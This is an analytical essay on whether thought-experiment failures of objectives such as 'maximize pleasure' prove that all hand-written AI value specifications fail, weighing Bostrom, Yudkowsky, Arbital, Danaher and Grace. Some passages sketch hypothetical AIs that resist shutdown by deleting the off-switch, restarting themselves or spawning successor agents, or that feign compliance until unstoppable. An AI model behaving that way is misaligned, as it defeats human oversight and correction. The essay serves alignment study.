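# Whether Failed Example Objectives Prove That Every Direct Value Specification Fails

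## The argument from failed objectives

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have a standard set of cautionary examples about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task. In each example, designers give the machine an objective that sounds benevolent, such as making people smile, maximizing pleasure or minimizing suffering, and disaster follows because the machine pursues the objective exactly as written. Several writers conclude that people cannot safely write down what they value and give the text to such a machine, and should instead give it a procedure for working out what to value. The question is what, if anything, justifies generalizing from perhaps a dozen examples to every text that anyone could write.

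### Objectives and utility functions

An AI's objective is whatever its designers built it to pursue. Theorists usually write an objective as a utility function, U, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. Since actions have uncertain results, the machine weights each outcome by its probability. If P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o when the machine takes action a, the expected utility of that action is

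EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

with the sum running over all the outcomes. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility. Only what U counts can influence the choice.

Suppose U counts hours of human smiling per day. One plan spends money on comedians and dentists and is certain to yield 10 billion hours. Another plan freezes every face on Earth into a smile, but has a 50% chance of failing and yielding nothing. If it works, eight billion people smile around the clock, for a total of 192 billion hours. Its expected utility is therefore 96 billion, so the maximizer picks it. U has no term for paralysis, so paralyzing people's faces does not lower the plan's expected utility.

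A weak machine with the same objective would do no harm because it could not freeze anyone's face, so the wording of an objective matters more as capability grows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought many of these examples to a wide audience, describes an AI whose objective is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, the AI can do this only by giving helpful answers, having a delightful personality and making money, and it gets better at all three with each improvement. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would achieve the objective more fully and reliably. Within the narrow range of actions open to a weak system, the objective as worded favors the same actions as the objective as intended, so tests on the weak system show nothing wrong.

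Bostrom grants that a superintelligence might understand what the sponsor meant. But its objective refers to the sponsor's happiness, not to anyone's intentions, so the AI would use that understanding only as a means to its objective, for example by pretending to do what the sponsor meant until nobody could stop it.

### Stating values, or stating how to find them

Bostrom calls the straightforward approach direct specification, in which the designers state the values or rules themselves and the AI follows them. They may give it rules, like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, or something to promote, like happiness. Either way, the designers have to decide what they want and then express it in terms a machine can apply. On the second task, Bostrom points out that programming languages have no built-in term for "happiness". A definition must ultimately be written in terms of mathematical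 operators and memory addresses, and paraphrasing happiness in other abstract words only postpones that work.

More modest objectives have the same problem. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, discusses the field's best-known example, an AI that maximizes the number of paperclips by turning all available resources, including people, into them. A definition of "paperclip" has to settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at the first use. If a paperclip must have some real chance of clipping paper, the maximizer has reason to leave some paper and people around, and Petersen observes that it becomes considerably less threatening. A single clause in a definition can therefore make an objective much safer as well as much more dangerous.

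The alternative is indirect normativity, in which the designers give the AI a procedure for finding out what to value. A simple version would tell it to do whatever people would have wanted it to do if they had thought long and carefully. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004). Roughly, the AI works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, then acts on the wishes that converge.

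An indirect objective describes a way of finding values instead of the values themselves, but somebody still has to write it, and it can contain mistakes too. The legal scholar John Danaher, summarizing Bostrom's options in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), warns that a slightly wrong procedure could have devastating results if the machine had a decisive advantage over everyone else.

### The Golem Genie

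The most systematic early survey of the failures appears in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper begins with a thought experiment. An unstoppably powerful genie appears and announces that it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce with great precision throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory anyone proposes. Nobody can amend the principles afterwards.

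Muehlhauser and Helm call this creature a Golem Genie, after the golem of Jewish folklore. In some stories, the golem does exactly what its maker tells it, such as polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper. The Golem Genie has "superpower," meaning that it can reshape reality by highly efficient methods that nobody expects. It also has "literalness," meaning that it recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values, and acts in ways that offend common sense.

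They argue that a superintelligence would have both superpower and literalness. They prefer the term "machine superoptimizer" because people tend to assume that anything intelligent is also honest and modest. Its superpower would come from technologies such as self-replicating nanotechnology. It could be literal because, in their view, common sense is a set of psychological adaptations that evolved in *Homo sapiens*, and an artificial mind need not have them. In the examples, superpower makes strange outcomes possible, and literalness removes the charitable reading that a human assistant would use to rule them out. A reader who rejects either assumption could therefore dispute nearly every verdict that follows.

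Pleasure gets the fullest treatment, under two definitions. One comes from neuroscience, where a growing consensus holds that pleasure is a "gloss" that brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to a sensation through extra neural activity, rather than a sensation itself. A machine maximizing pleasure in this sense could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to put the strongest possible gloss on everything people feel. Or it could rebuild their brains so that the gloss attaches to one easily supplied experience, such as lying motionless on the ground.

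The other, broader definition counts anything that functions as a reward signal, whether in a human brain or a digital mind. Under this definition, the machine doesn't need humans in particular. It could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its reward signal to the highest number it can.

Muehlhauser and Helm take readers' recoil from such worlds as a sign that people value things besides pleasure, so the verdict depends on that reaction. They mention that hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that only pleasure matters and that we should maximize it, still has defenders. A determined defender might accept some of these worlds as good.

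The argument against minimizing suffering is one sentence long. If the machine painlessly kills everybody, no human suffers, and no gentler policy can score better. In this case, few readers will need persuading that the outcome is bad.

The next objective is to satisfy human desires. Muehlhauser and Helm count a desire as satisfied only if what the person desires actually happens, so the machine can't succeed by merely convincing people that they have got what they wanted. It could still succeed by changing either the world or the desires, and they give two reasons to expect it to change the desires. One person's preferences often contradict each other, so no possible world satisfies them all, and different people's desires also conflict. Rewiring everyone to desire nothing except lying on the ground would remove both difficulties, and would probably take fewer resources than building and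 maintaining a utopia. They quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned against an AI that fulfills human values "by changing our values".

Rules also fail in their account. Two rules can conflict, so the machine must break one, and a set of rules can fail to cover a situation. Even a single rule can be impossible to obey. If a machine is ordered never to harm humans, every available action, including doing nothing, may harm someone. Danaher adds a case in which the machine obeys a rule with bad results. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. People come to harm all the time, so a superintelligent robot might decide that everybody would be safest in an artificial coma.

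Muehlhauser and Helm then ask where in the machine the rules would sit. If the rules are outside its objective, they are obstacles, and the machine has reason to remove them. It could delete the code that contains them or build new machines without them. If the rules are part of the objective, the designers must define words such as "harm" and "human", and defining harm as pain in the nervous system raises the same problems as an objective based on pleasure. A later paper, *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues on different grounds that duty-based ethics is "no royal road to safe AI", and that the difficulty of getting an AI to follow it completely is only part of the reason.

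Muehlhauser and Helm call their cases "intuition pumps", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for thought experiments that prompt an intuition. They concede that they cannot show that every existing moral theory would fail, and name more than a dozen that they have no space to test. They call their exercise the machine superoptimizer test, and readers can apply it to other theories. They look to cognitive science for stronger support, arguing that human values are complex and that people have poor insight into their own.

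They finally recommend value extrapolation, in which the AI works from the values people would hold if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have. They expect extrapolated values to be more consistent than present ones, and perhaps simpler, and to leave room for moral progress. They classify this approach as a kind of desire-satisfaction theory. So they did not take the disaster that follows from satisfying people's present desires as a reason to reject all desire-satisfaction theories, but looked for a better one.

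### Bostrom's turn to indirect normativity

Bostrom's examples resemble these, but he adds a step in which the designers try to repair the objective. A superintelligence told to make people smile paralyzes their facial muscles. The designers then add a patch, a clause that rules out the failure they noticed. The new objective is to make people smile without directly interfering with their facial muscles, so the superintelligence instead stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

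If the designers specify happiness itself instead of its outward signs, the AI implants electrodes in people's pleasure centers or, more efficiently, makes digital copies of people that replay one minute of drugged bliss forever on fast computers. An objective of avoiding a guilty conscience also fails, since the AI can remove whatever part of itself produces guilt.

Bostrom then extends the argument to objectives that are not on the list. He argues that even if people think as hard as they can and see no way an objective could go wrong, they should stay worried, because a superintelligence is shrewder than they are and may find a way that they missed. His point is about confidence, since people can persuade themselves that an objective is safe far more easily than they can find a safe one. He says explicitly that he is not claiming that no solution exists.

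Bostrom judges direct specification as a method more harshly. For a superintelligence that is to act freely in the world and promote some plausible human value, he thinks that writing out the complete objective in code "appears to be hopelessly out of reach". Petersen takes this phrase as his own starting point. Bostrom thinks direct specification might work if people had extraordinarily simple goals, such as wanting the digits of pi and caring about nothing else. He also gives it some chance for what he calls domesticity, where the AI's objective confines it to a small task and a small effect on the world. He takes no reassurance from legal systems, the nearest thing to a working rulebook, partly because judges and juries supply the common sense that the text lacks.

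Bostrom also has another reason, besides the failed objectives, for preferring an indirect method. Even if engineers could install any objective exactly as they intended, they would still have to choose one. He notes that no ethical theory has the support of a majority of philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and that every past age held moral beliefs that now look appalling. Permanently installing today's beliefs would therefore probably preserve some grave moral error.

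Even the right theory leaves many details to settle. Someone who is sure that only pleasure matters must still decide how to weigh intensity against duration, whether pleasures cancel pains, and whether two identical copies of a happy brain state count twice. Bostrom holds that a mistake on any one of these questions could be catastrophic, so avoiding that risk requires getting every answer right. With ten independent questions and an 80 percent chance of answering each correctly, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent.

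He proposes that designers delegate the choice of values to a superintelligence, which would be better than people at this kind of thinking. They would state an abstract condition that the right values must meet and let it find those values. Someone who found all the failed objectives unconvincing could still accept this part of his case, since it rests on moral uncertainty and would apply even to a system that interpreted its instructions with perfect common sense.

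Danaher states the inference from examples most plainly and calls it the counterexample problem. Every moral rule "that we know of" leads to a terrible result in some cases. The rule of doing the most good, for instance, seems to permit killing one person to give five others the organs. Humans draw back from such results because they share certain intuitions. A machine may lack those intuitions, so, the argument goes, direct specification cannot ensure a good outcome. This argument draws a conclusion about direct specification as a method from a premise about the rules people know.

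### Three conclusions of rising strength

At least three different claims can pass under the heading "direct specification fails":

(a) The objectives that people have examined so far fail.

(b) Every short, hand-written objective fails when a superintelligence maximizes it.

(c) Every direct specification fails, at any length and under any degree of optimization.

An objective "fails" here if the people who wrote it would consider the outcome a disaster. The claims lead to different advice. A designer who accepts only (a) should keep looking for a better objective and test it hard. One who accepts (b) can still write a much longer specification, or build a machine that does not maximize. Only (c) rules out direct specification altogether.

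Conclusion (a) needs support case by case. To show that an objective fails, a critic only has to describe one outcome that the machine could bring about and that the objective scores above every acceptable outcome. The critic need not predict what the machine will do, because whatever a maximizer picks must score at least as high as the outcome described, and so cannot be acceptable. Muehlhauser and Helm can therefore say that they do not know exactly what a pleasure-maximizing machine would do and still expect it to go wrong. A defender of the objective can still dispute whether the machine could bring about the outcome, whether the objective gives it that score, and whether it is bad.

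Conclusion (b) covers an unlimited number of objectives, most of them never written down, and a single sound one would refute it. It therefore needs either a general reason why every short objective must fail or evidence that the failed objectives are a fair sample of the short objectives careful people could write. The usual candidate for a general reason is the complexity of value, the thesis that human values have no short complete description, but a proof about what maximization does to any imperfect objective would also work.

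A defender of indirect normativity needs a reason for (b) that applies to short statements of values but not to short descriptions of how to find them. Yudkowsky's definition of coherent extrapolated volition is such a description, written by hand and short enough to fit in one sentence. If the reason for (b) is that no short text can safely guide a maximizer, it counts against that definition as much as against "maximize pleasure".

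Conclusion (c) requires the argument to extend further still, in two ways. Most of the standard failed objectives fit on one line, so the argument must also cover specifications as long as a legal code or longer. The examples also depend on a machine that searches without limit for the highest score, so the argument must cover machines that pursue an objective only up to a point.

Read strictly, (c) means that no adequate specification exists. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a utility function, because if human values rank outcomes consistently, some function represents that ranking, even if it is far too long for anyone to write out. More plausibly, (c) means that people could not write an adequate specification, or could not recognize one as adequate before they had to rely on it. Bostrom makes a similar claim about rules. He thinks it is probably beyond human ability to write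 a complex set of detailed rules for highly diverse circumstances and get it right on the first attempt. On this reading, supporting (c) requires facts about human foresight and the opportunities for testing and correction, as well as facts about values.

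## The case that the failures share one cause

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, treats the failed objectives as illustrations of one mechanism. In his view, human values contain a great deal of information and a one-line objective contains very little, so a machine that searches hard enough will find an outcome that satisfies the objective and almost nothing else that people care about. Failed designs for perpetual-motion machines play a similar role. They help students see what goes wrong, but the conservation of energy rules out even the designs that nobody has drawn yet. If he is right, it hardly matters that the list of failed objectives is short or that critics chose it.

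Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) makes the case with a thought experiment that involves no AI. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't reach her because you are in a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to make whatever outcome you specify more probable. You can't instruct it in English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favor futures in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a second-story window and breaks her neck.

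Neither plan would occur to a human rescuer, and Yudkowsky thinks this is why the wish sounds safe. People do not consider plans they would strongly reject, so they do not notice that their wording permits such plans. The wish also leaves out much more than her survival. You care whether she is burned or traumatized, and you would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but perhaps not the death of a stranger. You cannot tell in advance which of these concerns the device's plan will involve, so Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

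The post's claim is about how much information the objective has to contain. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected that people were misreading it as a prediction that superintelligent machines would fail to understand human values.

### Complexity of value

Yudkowsky measures that information with a tool from computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity (or algorithmic complexity) of a piece of data x is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it:

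K(x) = min { length(p) : program p outputs x }.

The first million digits of pi have low complexity, because a few lines of code will generate them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. For values, the program would have to reproduce something like all the judgments a person would make about possible outcomes. Yudkowsky accepts that the complexity of these judgments is finite, since brains are finite, but expects it to be large.

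Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, fairness, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation.

Arbital argues against shortening the list by treating some items as mere means to others, such as freedom as a means to happiness. A weak machine built to maximize happiness might well give people a little more freedom, but a powerful one would do better by producing large numbers of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. Anyone who objects to that result values freedom for its own sake.

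Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) offers a similar test for people who believe they have found the one principle an AI needs. Suppose someone proposes maximizing complexity. When asked about a mother's love for her children, they answer that the machine would encourage it because family relationships are complex. But a machine that was really maximizing complexity would also check whether anything else was more complex. The answer also shows that complexity isn't all the proposer values, because they recommend it on the ground that it leads to love. To hold the principle sincerely, they would have to value a mother's love only for the complexity it adds.

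These tests show that most people have several values that do not reduce to one another, but not that describing those values takes much space. Twenty values could fit on a page if each had a short definition.

Arbital answers that the individual items are complicated too. Suppose you try to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. It suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, then a person in a perfect simulation. You say that relationships must be real, and it asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer gives the AI a new fact that it could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

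There is also a general reason not to expect a short description of something unless there is special reason to think one exists. There are 256^1000 possible strings of 1,000 bytes, but only about 256^990 programs of 990 bytes or fewer, so at most about one string in 10^24 can be shortened by even ten bytes. (Arbital gives the figure as fewer than one in 1,024, which is true but far too weak, since that is roughly the limit for saving ten bits.)

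The weak point is the comparison with a randomly chosen string. The recorded positions of the planets look disordered, yet they follow from a few short laws. Yudkowsky doesn't expect values to have a similarly short description, because evolution left people with what *Fake Utility Functions* calls "a thousand shards of desire". A mother, for example, does not derive her love for her daughter from anything more basic. But this describes the motives people have, which include cravings many would gladly lose. The values people would endorse after careful thought might be fewer and simpler. Arbital concedes that nobody can settle the matter without a theory of what makes value judgments correct.

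The thesis doesn't rule out short descriptions of how to find values, and a defender of indirect normativity needs such descriptions to be possible. Arbital applies the thesis only to an AI that must be complete when its designers finish it, with no further data from observing people. Coherent extrapolated volition instead directs the machine to human minds, which already contain the missing information. This doesn't make the procedure safe, and Arbital lists finding a good rule of this kind as an unsolved problem.

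### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that an objective can contain most human values and still fail to produce most of the value, which is why the high complexity of those values is a worry. The essay describes a mind with almost everything that humans value except boredom, the desire not to repeat the same thing. The mind finds one superb experience and replays it forever, across all the space it can reach. Nothing is wrong with any single moment, but Yudkowsky expects readers to find the whole nearly worthless.

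The post gives two more cases of the same kind. One mind has all the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend or made a discovery when it has done neither. Another makes real discoveries, but there is nobody conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored. A mind that never tries anything new will miss better options, but an efficient maximizer explores only while exploring is likely to turn up something better, and then repeats the best option it has found. Humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as a peculiarity of how people evolved that most possible maximizers would lack. Human boredom is also hard to write down. For example, *In Praise of Boredom*, another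 of Yudkowsky's posts, points out that people do not want to become bored with breathing.

The general claim, called the fragility of value, is that a specification missing a small part can lose nearly all of the value. *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where many of these debates took place, compares this to dialing a phone number. Getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect you to someone who is 90 percent similar to your friend. In Arbital's version, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might produce none of the value, rather than 95 percent of it, if the missing 50 bytes were the ones that required somebody to be conscious.

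### From smiles to simulated worlds

If value is complex and fragile, patches should keep failing. Arbital's *Patch resistance* works through an example in which designers want an AI to do good. In ordinary life, good goes with happiness and happiness goes with smiling, so they tell the AI to increase smiling.

This starting point was a real proposal. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) quotes a 2001 paper in which Bill Hibbard suggested that machines learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that designers then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky predicted that the result would be a galaxy tiled with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that people able to build a superintelligence could also build in recognition good enough to prevent this.

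In Arbital's example, the AI proposes to force people to smile by attaching metal pins to their lips. The designers see that people who smile as much as possible need not be happy, so they redefine the objective as the brain states that have usually produced smiles. The AI correctly generalizes from these states to pleasure and proposes giving people heroin. The designers exclude artificial drugs, and the AI proposes a genetic modification that makes people's bodies produce high levels of opiates. The designers explain that happiness should come from the kinds of events that naturally cause it, and the AI proposes to put everyone in a simulated world, as in the film *The Matrix*.

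Excluding one bad outcome leads the AI to another. To use invented numbers, suppose the objective gives an ordinary good life a score of 100, heroin 1,000, engineered opiates 950 and the simulated world 900. If the designers rule out heroin, the AI chooses engineered opiates, the highest-scoring option left. The patch doesn't raise the good life's score, so patching works only once the designers have excluded every bad outcome that scores above 100.

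The story includes only a few patches, and nothing in it shows that the next one would fail. Arbital expects that a great many would be needed because it holds that human values have many independent parts, so getting one right does nothing to fix the others. The example therefore relies on complexity of value and cannot also be evidence for it. A defender of patching could point out that the proposals improve, since some people might choose a sufficiently good simulation but nobody wants pins through their lips. Yudkowsky can answer that, if value is fragile, an objective may get closer to the right one while the outcomes remain nearly worthless, but that answer depends on how strong the case for fragility is.

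Arbital separates these failures from another kind, which it illustrates with a shutdown button. The designers write a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it because the AI can achieve more of its objective if nobody can switch it off. The designers then penalize the AI a million points for deleting or blocking the function. The AI lets the shutdown happen, but first writes a program that will restart it. When they penalize the AI for running after a shutdown, it builds a separate agent to continue its work while it is off.

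Here too each patch leads to a similar failure, but the complexity of human values is not the cause. A machine with almost any objective, even just making paperclips, would have the same reason to avoid being switched off. The button is an obstacle, like the rules outside the objective that Muehlhauser and Helm expect a machine to remove. In the happiness example there is no obstacle. The AI pursues its objective as written, but the objective is wrong. Stories about machines that resist shutdown or evade rules may be good reasons for worry, but they are not further evidence that values are complex.

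### The contrast with factual knowledge

People learn most subjects without a separate patch for every case, and Arbital explains why values should be different. Evolution shaped human brains to answer questions such as where to find fruit and whether brightly colored snakes are poisonous. The same brains later worked out general relativity, which evolution had not prepared them to do. Arbital attributes this to a simple core of learning about the world, which is roughly to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. A mind that has enough of this core to handle some factual questions can apply it to very different ones.

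According to the thesis, values have no such core. An AI that behaves well on problems A, B and C may therefore behave badly on a very different problem D, because D may depend on a value that the others didn't involve. Experience also corrects mistaken beliefs in a way that it doesn't correct mistaken values. A mind with false beliefs about physics will see its rockets crash, but a mind that does not care about boredom can have perfectly accurate beliefs and succeed at everything it tries.

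The history of AI has a parallel, though it does not clearly favor Yudkowsky's side. Burglars and earthquakes both set off burglar alarms, so a ringing alarm probably means a burglar, unless you hear that there has been an earthquake. Early researchers tried to express such reasoning in formal logic and, according to Arbital, ended up with endless special cases. Later researchers represented the causes directly in a Bayesian network, a compact model that gave all the right inferences.

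Arbital concludes that endless patching is a sign of trying to capture something with tools too simple for it, which seems right. But in this case a simple solution did exist, and researchers had been using the wrong concepts. Before it was found, they could not have told from the patches whether there was one. The same is true of the patches to "maximize happiness".

### Does complexity make value fragile?

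Complexity and fragility are separate claims, and neither implies the other. A ten-digit phone number is simple, but one wrong digit makes it useless. A large photograph contains millions of bytes, but you can change one pixel in twenty and still recognize everyone in it. Arbital therefore lists fragility as a separate proposition.

How much is lost when one value is missing depends on how values combine. Suppose there are 20 equally important values, each scored from 0 to 1. If the total is their average, a future that scores 0 on one value and 1 on the rest still gets 95 percent. If the total is their product, that future gets nothing, and even one that scores 0.9 on all 20 gets only 0.9^20, or about 12 percent.

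*No easy eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, treats the value of the future as a product of many factors and argues that most plausible moral views are "fussy" about what counts as a near-best future. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the same work, says that doing badly on any one factor is enough to lose most of the value. But that loss is measured against the best future people could achieve. A world that reached 12 percent of that value might still be far better than today's, and its designers probably wouldn't call it a disaster. Value can be fragile in this sense even if many imperfect objectives turn out tolerably well.

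Yudkowsky's own version is also more limited than the phone number analogy suggests. *Value is Fragile* says that losing a single human value would destroy everything only in some cases. *In Praise of Boredom* ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness highest among the values whose loss would destroy most of the future's value, and adds that humans might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these three.

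Suppose 3 out of 20 values are critical in this way, and designers forget 5 of the 20 at random. The chance that they forget at least one critical value is then about 60 percent. This is alarming but well short of certain, and designers who knew which three were critical would take care to include them.

A small target is not always hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. But engineers could try again after a crash, while Yudkowsky's cases assume a machine that nobody can correct once it has started. Fragility also matters much more when a machine pushes its objective to an extreme, because a proxy that used to track true value may then stop tracking it.

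### Complex values, simple futures

Wei Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) accepts that human values are complex but questions whether complex values must lead to a complex outcome. Dai imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a vastly stronger desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to produce pleasure. As long as it can't do this, the alien lives much like a human. If it passes on its values to a superintelligence, the universe ends up very simple, even though the alien's values are at least as complex as ours.

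People might resemble the alien more than they suppose. Most human desires do not grow with the resources available. For example, people don't need a galaxy's resources to have good friends or a good reputation. Perhaps only a few values would still benefit from more resources once people had those of the whole universe. An AI with only those few values could deliver almost everything people want, and designers might be able to write them by hand. Dai offers this as a possibility to investigate and is unsure whether it holds.

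Suppose 19 values are each worth at most 1 unit and one planet can satisfy them all, while a twentieth value adds 1 unit for every star used. With 100 billion stars, the twentieth value accounts for all but 19 units of the total. An AI that had only the twentieth value would lose less than a billionth of the possible total.

As Dai notes, this works only if the values are added together. If they are multiplied, leaving out a value that needs hardly any resources can reduce the total to zero, so the designers have to include it. The example of boredom suggests that at least some values multiply, since endless copies of a wonderful experience seem to add very little.

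Adding values also has a consequence that few people would accept. The 19 modest values might include the lives and friendships of everyone now on Earth. By this arithmetic, an AI that destroyed them to use one more planet would sacrifice almost none of the total value, but its designers would still call the result a disaster. Dai's argument shows that a short objective might capture nearly all the value on some ways of counting. To make it safe, designers would also have to protect the things that count for little in the total, which would bring back much of the complexity they had hoped to avoid.

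### How far the mechanism reaches

If human values are complex and fragile, and no short text can specify them, then conclusion (b), which covers every short, hand-written objective, follows. Conclusion (a) also follows for the examined objectives that are short.

Claim (b) is slightly weaker than it sounds, because Arbital says only that there is no "reliably knowable" way to state good enough values briefly, given acceptable methods of building AI. A very short program might pick out human values by re-running evolution until a species like ours appeared. Arbital sets this aside because it would take an absurd amount of computing and would create and discard some hundred billion intelligent species. A usable short objective might conceivably exist, but the thesis implies that nobody could know it was safe.

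Conclusion (c), which covers texts of any length, does not follow, because a long enough text could contain all the information that a short one lacks. Reaching (c) requires a practical claim about what people can write. Arbital makes such a claim when it compares writing code that defines worthwhile happiness to writing, by hand, a rule that recognizes pictures of cats. Programmers never managed to write that rule, and machines learned to recognize cats from examples instead.

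Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) similarly advises designers to have an AI learn human values in detail and build on them. It describes the problem as solvable, though not simply. Even if the comparison with cats is right, the mechanism concerns only where an objective has its maximum, and a machine may stop well short of that point.

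## The case that the examples refute only themselves

Showing that a pleasure-maximizing machine would end in disaster refutes one objective. Several writers doubt that the whole list of failed objectives shows much about objectives not on it. Some accept every example and question only the generalization to all direct value specifications, while others think the examples depend on a kind of machine that nobody would build.

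### Danaher's reconstruction

In 2013, Danaher rebuilt Muehlhauser and Helm's argument as numbered premises in a two-part essay for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank). Its target is what he calls the naive response to worries about superintelligence. Danaher considered phrasing this response as a plan to give the machine "our" values, but the essay's first part rejects that wording because people's values conflict and some are violent. The version he settled on runs roughly as follows:

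(5*) People could easily program a superintelligence with the best available moral values or rules.

(6*) A superintelligence with those values or rules would not be "unfriendly", meaning that it would not cause a disaster.

(7*) So people can avoid the disaster.

The failed objectives are an attack on (6*):

(8) If the best available values or rules have disastrous implications when followed strictly, a superintelligence will probably make those implications real.

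(9) The best available accounts of moral values and rules have at least one such implication.

(10) So even a superintelligence with the best available values or rules will probably be unfriendly.

The argument depends almost entirely on (9). Danaher points out that nobody could show that every existing or future account has a disastrous implication. At best, counterexamples defeat the theories proposed so far. They may not defeat even all of those, since Muehlhauser and Helm themselves have hopes for value extrapolation. So they examine only a sample of theories, which may not be representative.

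Danaher thinks the sample is good enough for its purpose, which is to show that the naive response is naive. That seems right, since (5*) is the claim that the job is easy. But the sample gives no reason to reject the view that the job is hard and that a better written objective might still do it.

Defenders of the examples usually answer that critics take them too literally. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2014) attacked several of the best-known scenarios in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied that the scenarios are "merely illustrative". On this view, designers can probably guard against any particular failure, but there will be too many for anyone to list by imagining exotic disasters. This is a fair reply, but if the scenarios only illustrate the claim that failures are too numerous to list, that claim needs other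 support.

### No bad case in any possible world

Danaher also asks whether the argument relies on too strict a standard, taken from philosophy. Philosophers tend to count a theory as a failure if it gives the wrong answer in any possible world, so one ingenious counterexample can refute an account of knowledge or causation. He observes that writers on AI risk similarly tend to treat their argument as correct unless somebody can rule out disaster in every physically possible world. Engineers usually show only that a bridge will carry its likely loads with a safety margin, not that it would survive a meteorite.

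Danaher sketches a counterargument but doesn't pursue the question further. A superintelligence might eventually be able to bring about any physically possible world, so its designers have to make sure that it would do nothing terrible in any of them.

The answer is only partly right, because a machine that could bring about any world will not bring about all of them. An objective can therefore misjudge thousands of worlds and do no harm, provided that it never ranks a bad one highest.

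Many of moral philosophy's counterexamples do not meet this condition, so counting counterexamples overstates the number of catastrophes. It is repugnant for a theory to recommend killing one person to give five others the organs, but the best world by that theory's standards need not contain any such killings, since a superintelligence could presumably grow the organs. Worlds full of drugged or digital pleasure are more worrying because some theories do rank them highest. Danaher discounts one of Muehlhauser and Helm's problems with rules, the machine that must break a rule whatever it does. He thinks no choice is wrong in a true moral dilemma, so he sees nothing to fear in the machine's making one.

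On the other hand, designers don't know in advance which world an objective will rank highest, so they may have to check many. Engineers are also stricter when a collapse would come too late for them to learn from it. Before building a bridge far larger than any other, they would want a detailed model of it, however well the smaller ones had stood. An objective can be safe without giving the right answer in every possible world, but people may need to examine nearly every possible world to know that it is safe.

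### Missing noses

Yudkowsky's examples of the fragility of value each remove a value entirely, such as boredom or consciousness. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that this shows only that value is lost when one of its components is completely absent. Human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but most mistakes are smaller. Grace says she does not know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and asks whether the AI would have a slightly different concept of justice or care a little more about satisfaction relative to joy.

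Part of Grace's case concerns machines that learn values from data, which raises separate issues. But she had already made a similar objection about written descriptions, using nostrils as the example instead of the nose. In the usual examples, one writer spends an hour imagining how a more ignorant person might go wrong. If a hundred people instead spent a hundred years on a very detailed description (20 million hours, at 2,000 working hours a year each), Grace could imagine the result coming quite close, though she had no good sense of how close.

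The best reply is that effort removes only the mistakes that somebody notices. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence may find a flaw that people missed, and this applies to a hundred people as well as to one. Nobody has a measure of distance between value systems, so "slightly wrong" has no settled meaning. Two objectives that seem almost identical to a person may be far apart in the terms that a machine uses. An objective that stayed close to true value in every situation would be safe even if a maximizer pursued it. The dangerous kind is close in familiar situations and far off in strange ones, and a hundred careful people who had known only familiar situations might well write one.

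Grace has another argument that does not depend on how good the description is. People would probably still disagree somewhat after long reflection, and even one person might end up with different values depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore form a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, its future should be no worse in expectation than one shaped by other people. So a critic has to show that an objective is too far from human values, not just that it is imperfect, and nobody knows how close it needs to be.

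This shifts some, but not all, of the burden of proof back to the pessimists. The region could still be very small compared with the range of objectives people might write, and Grace's argument gives no estimate of its size.

### Correcting errors along the way

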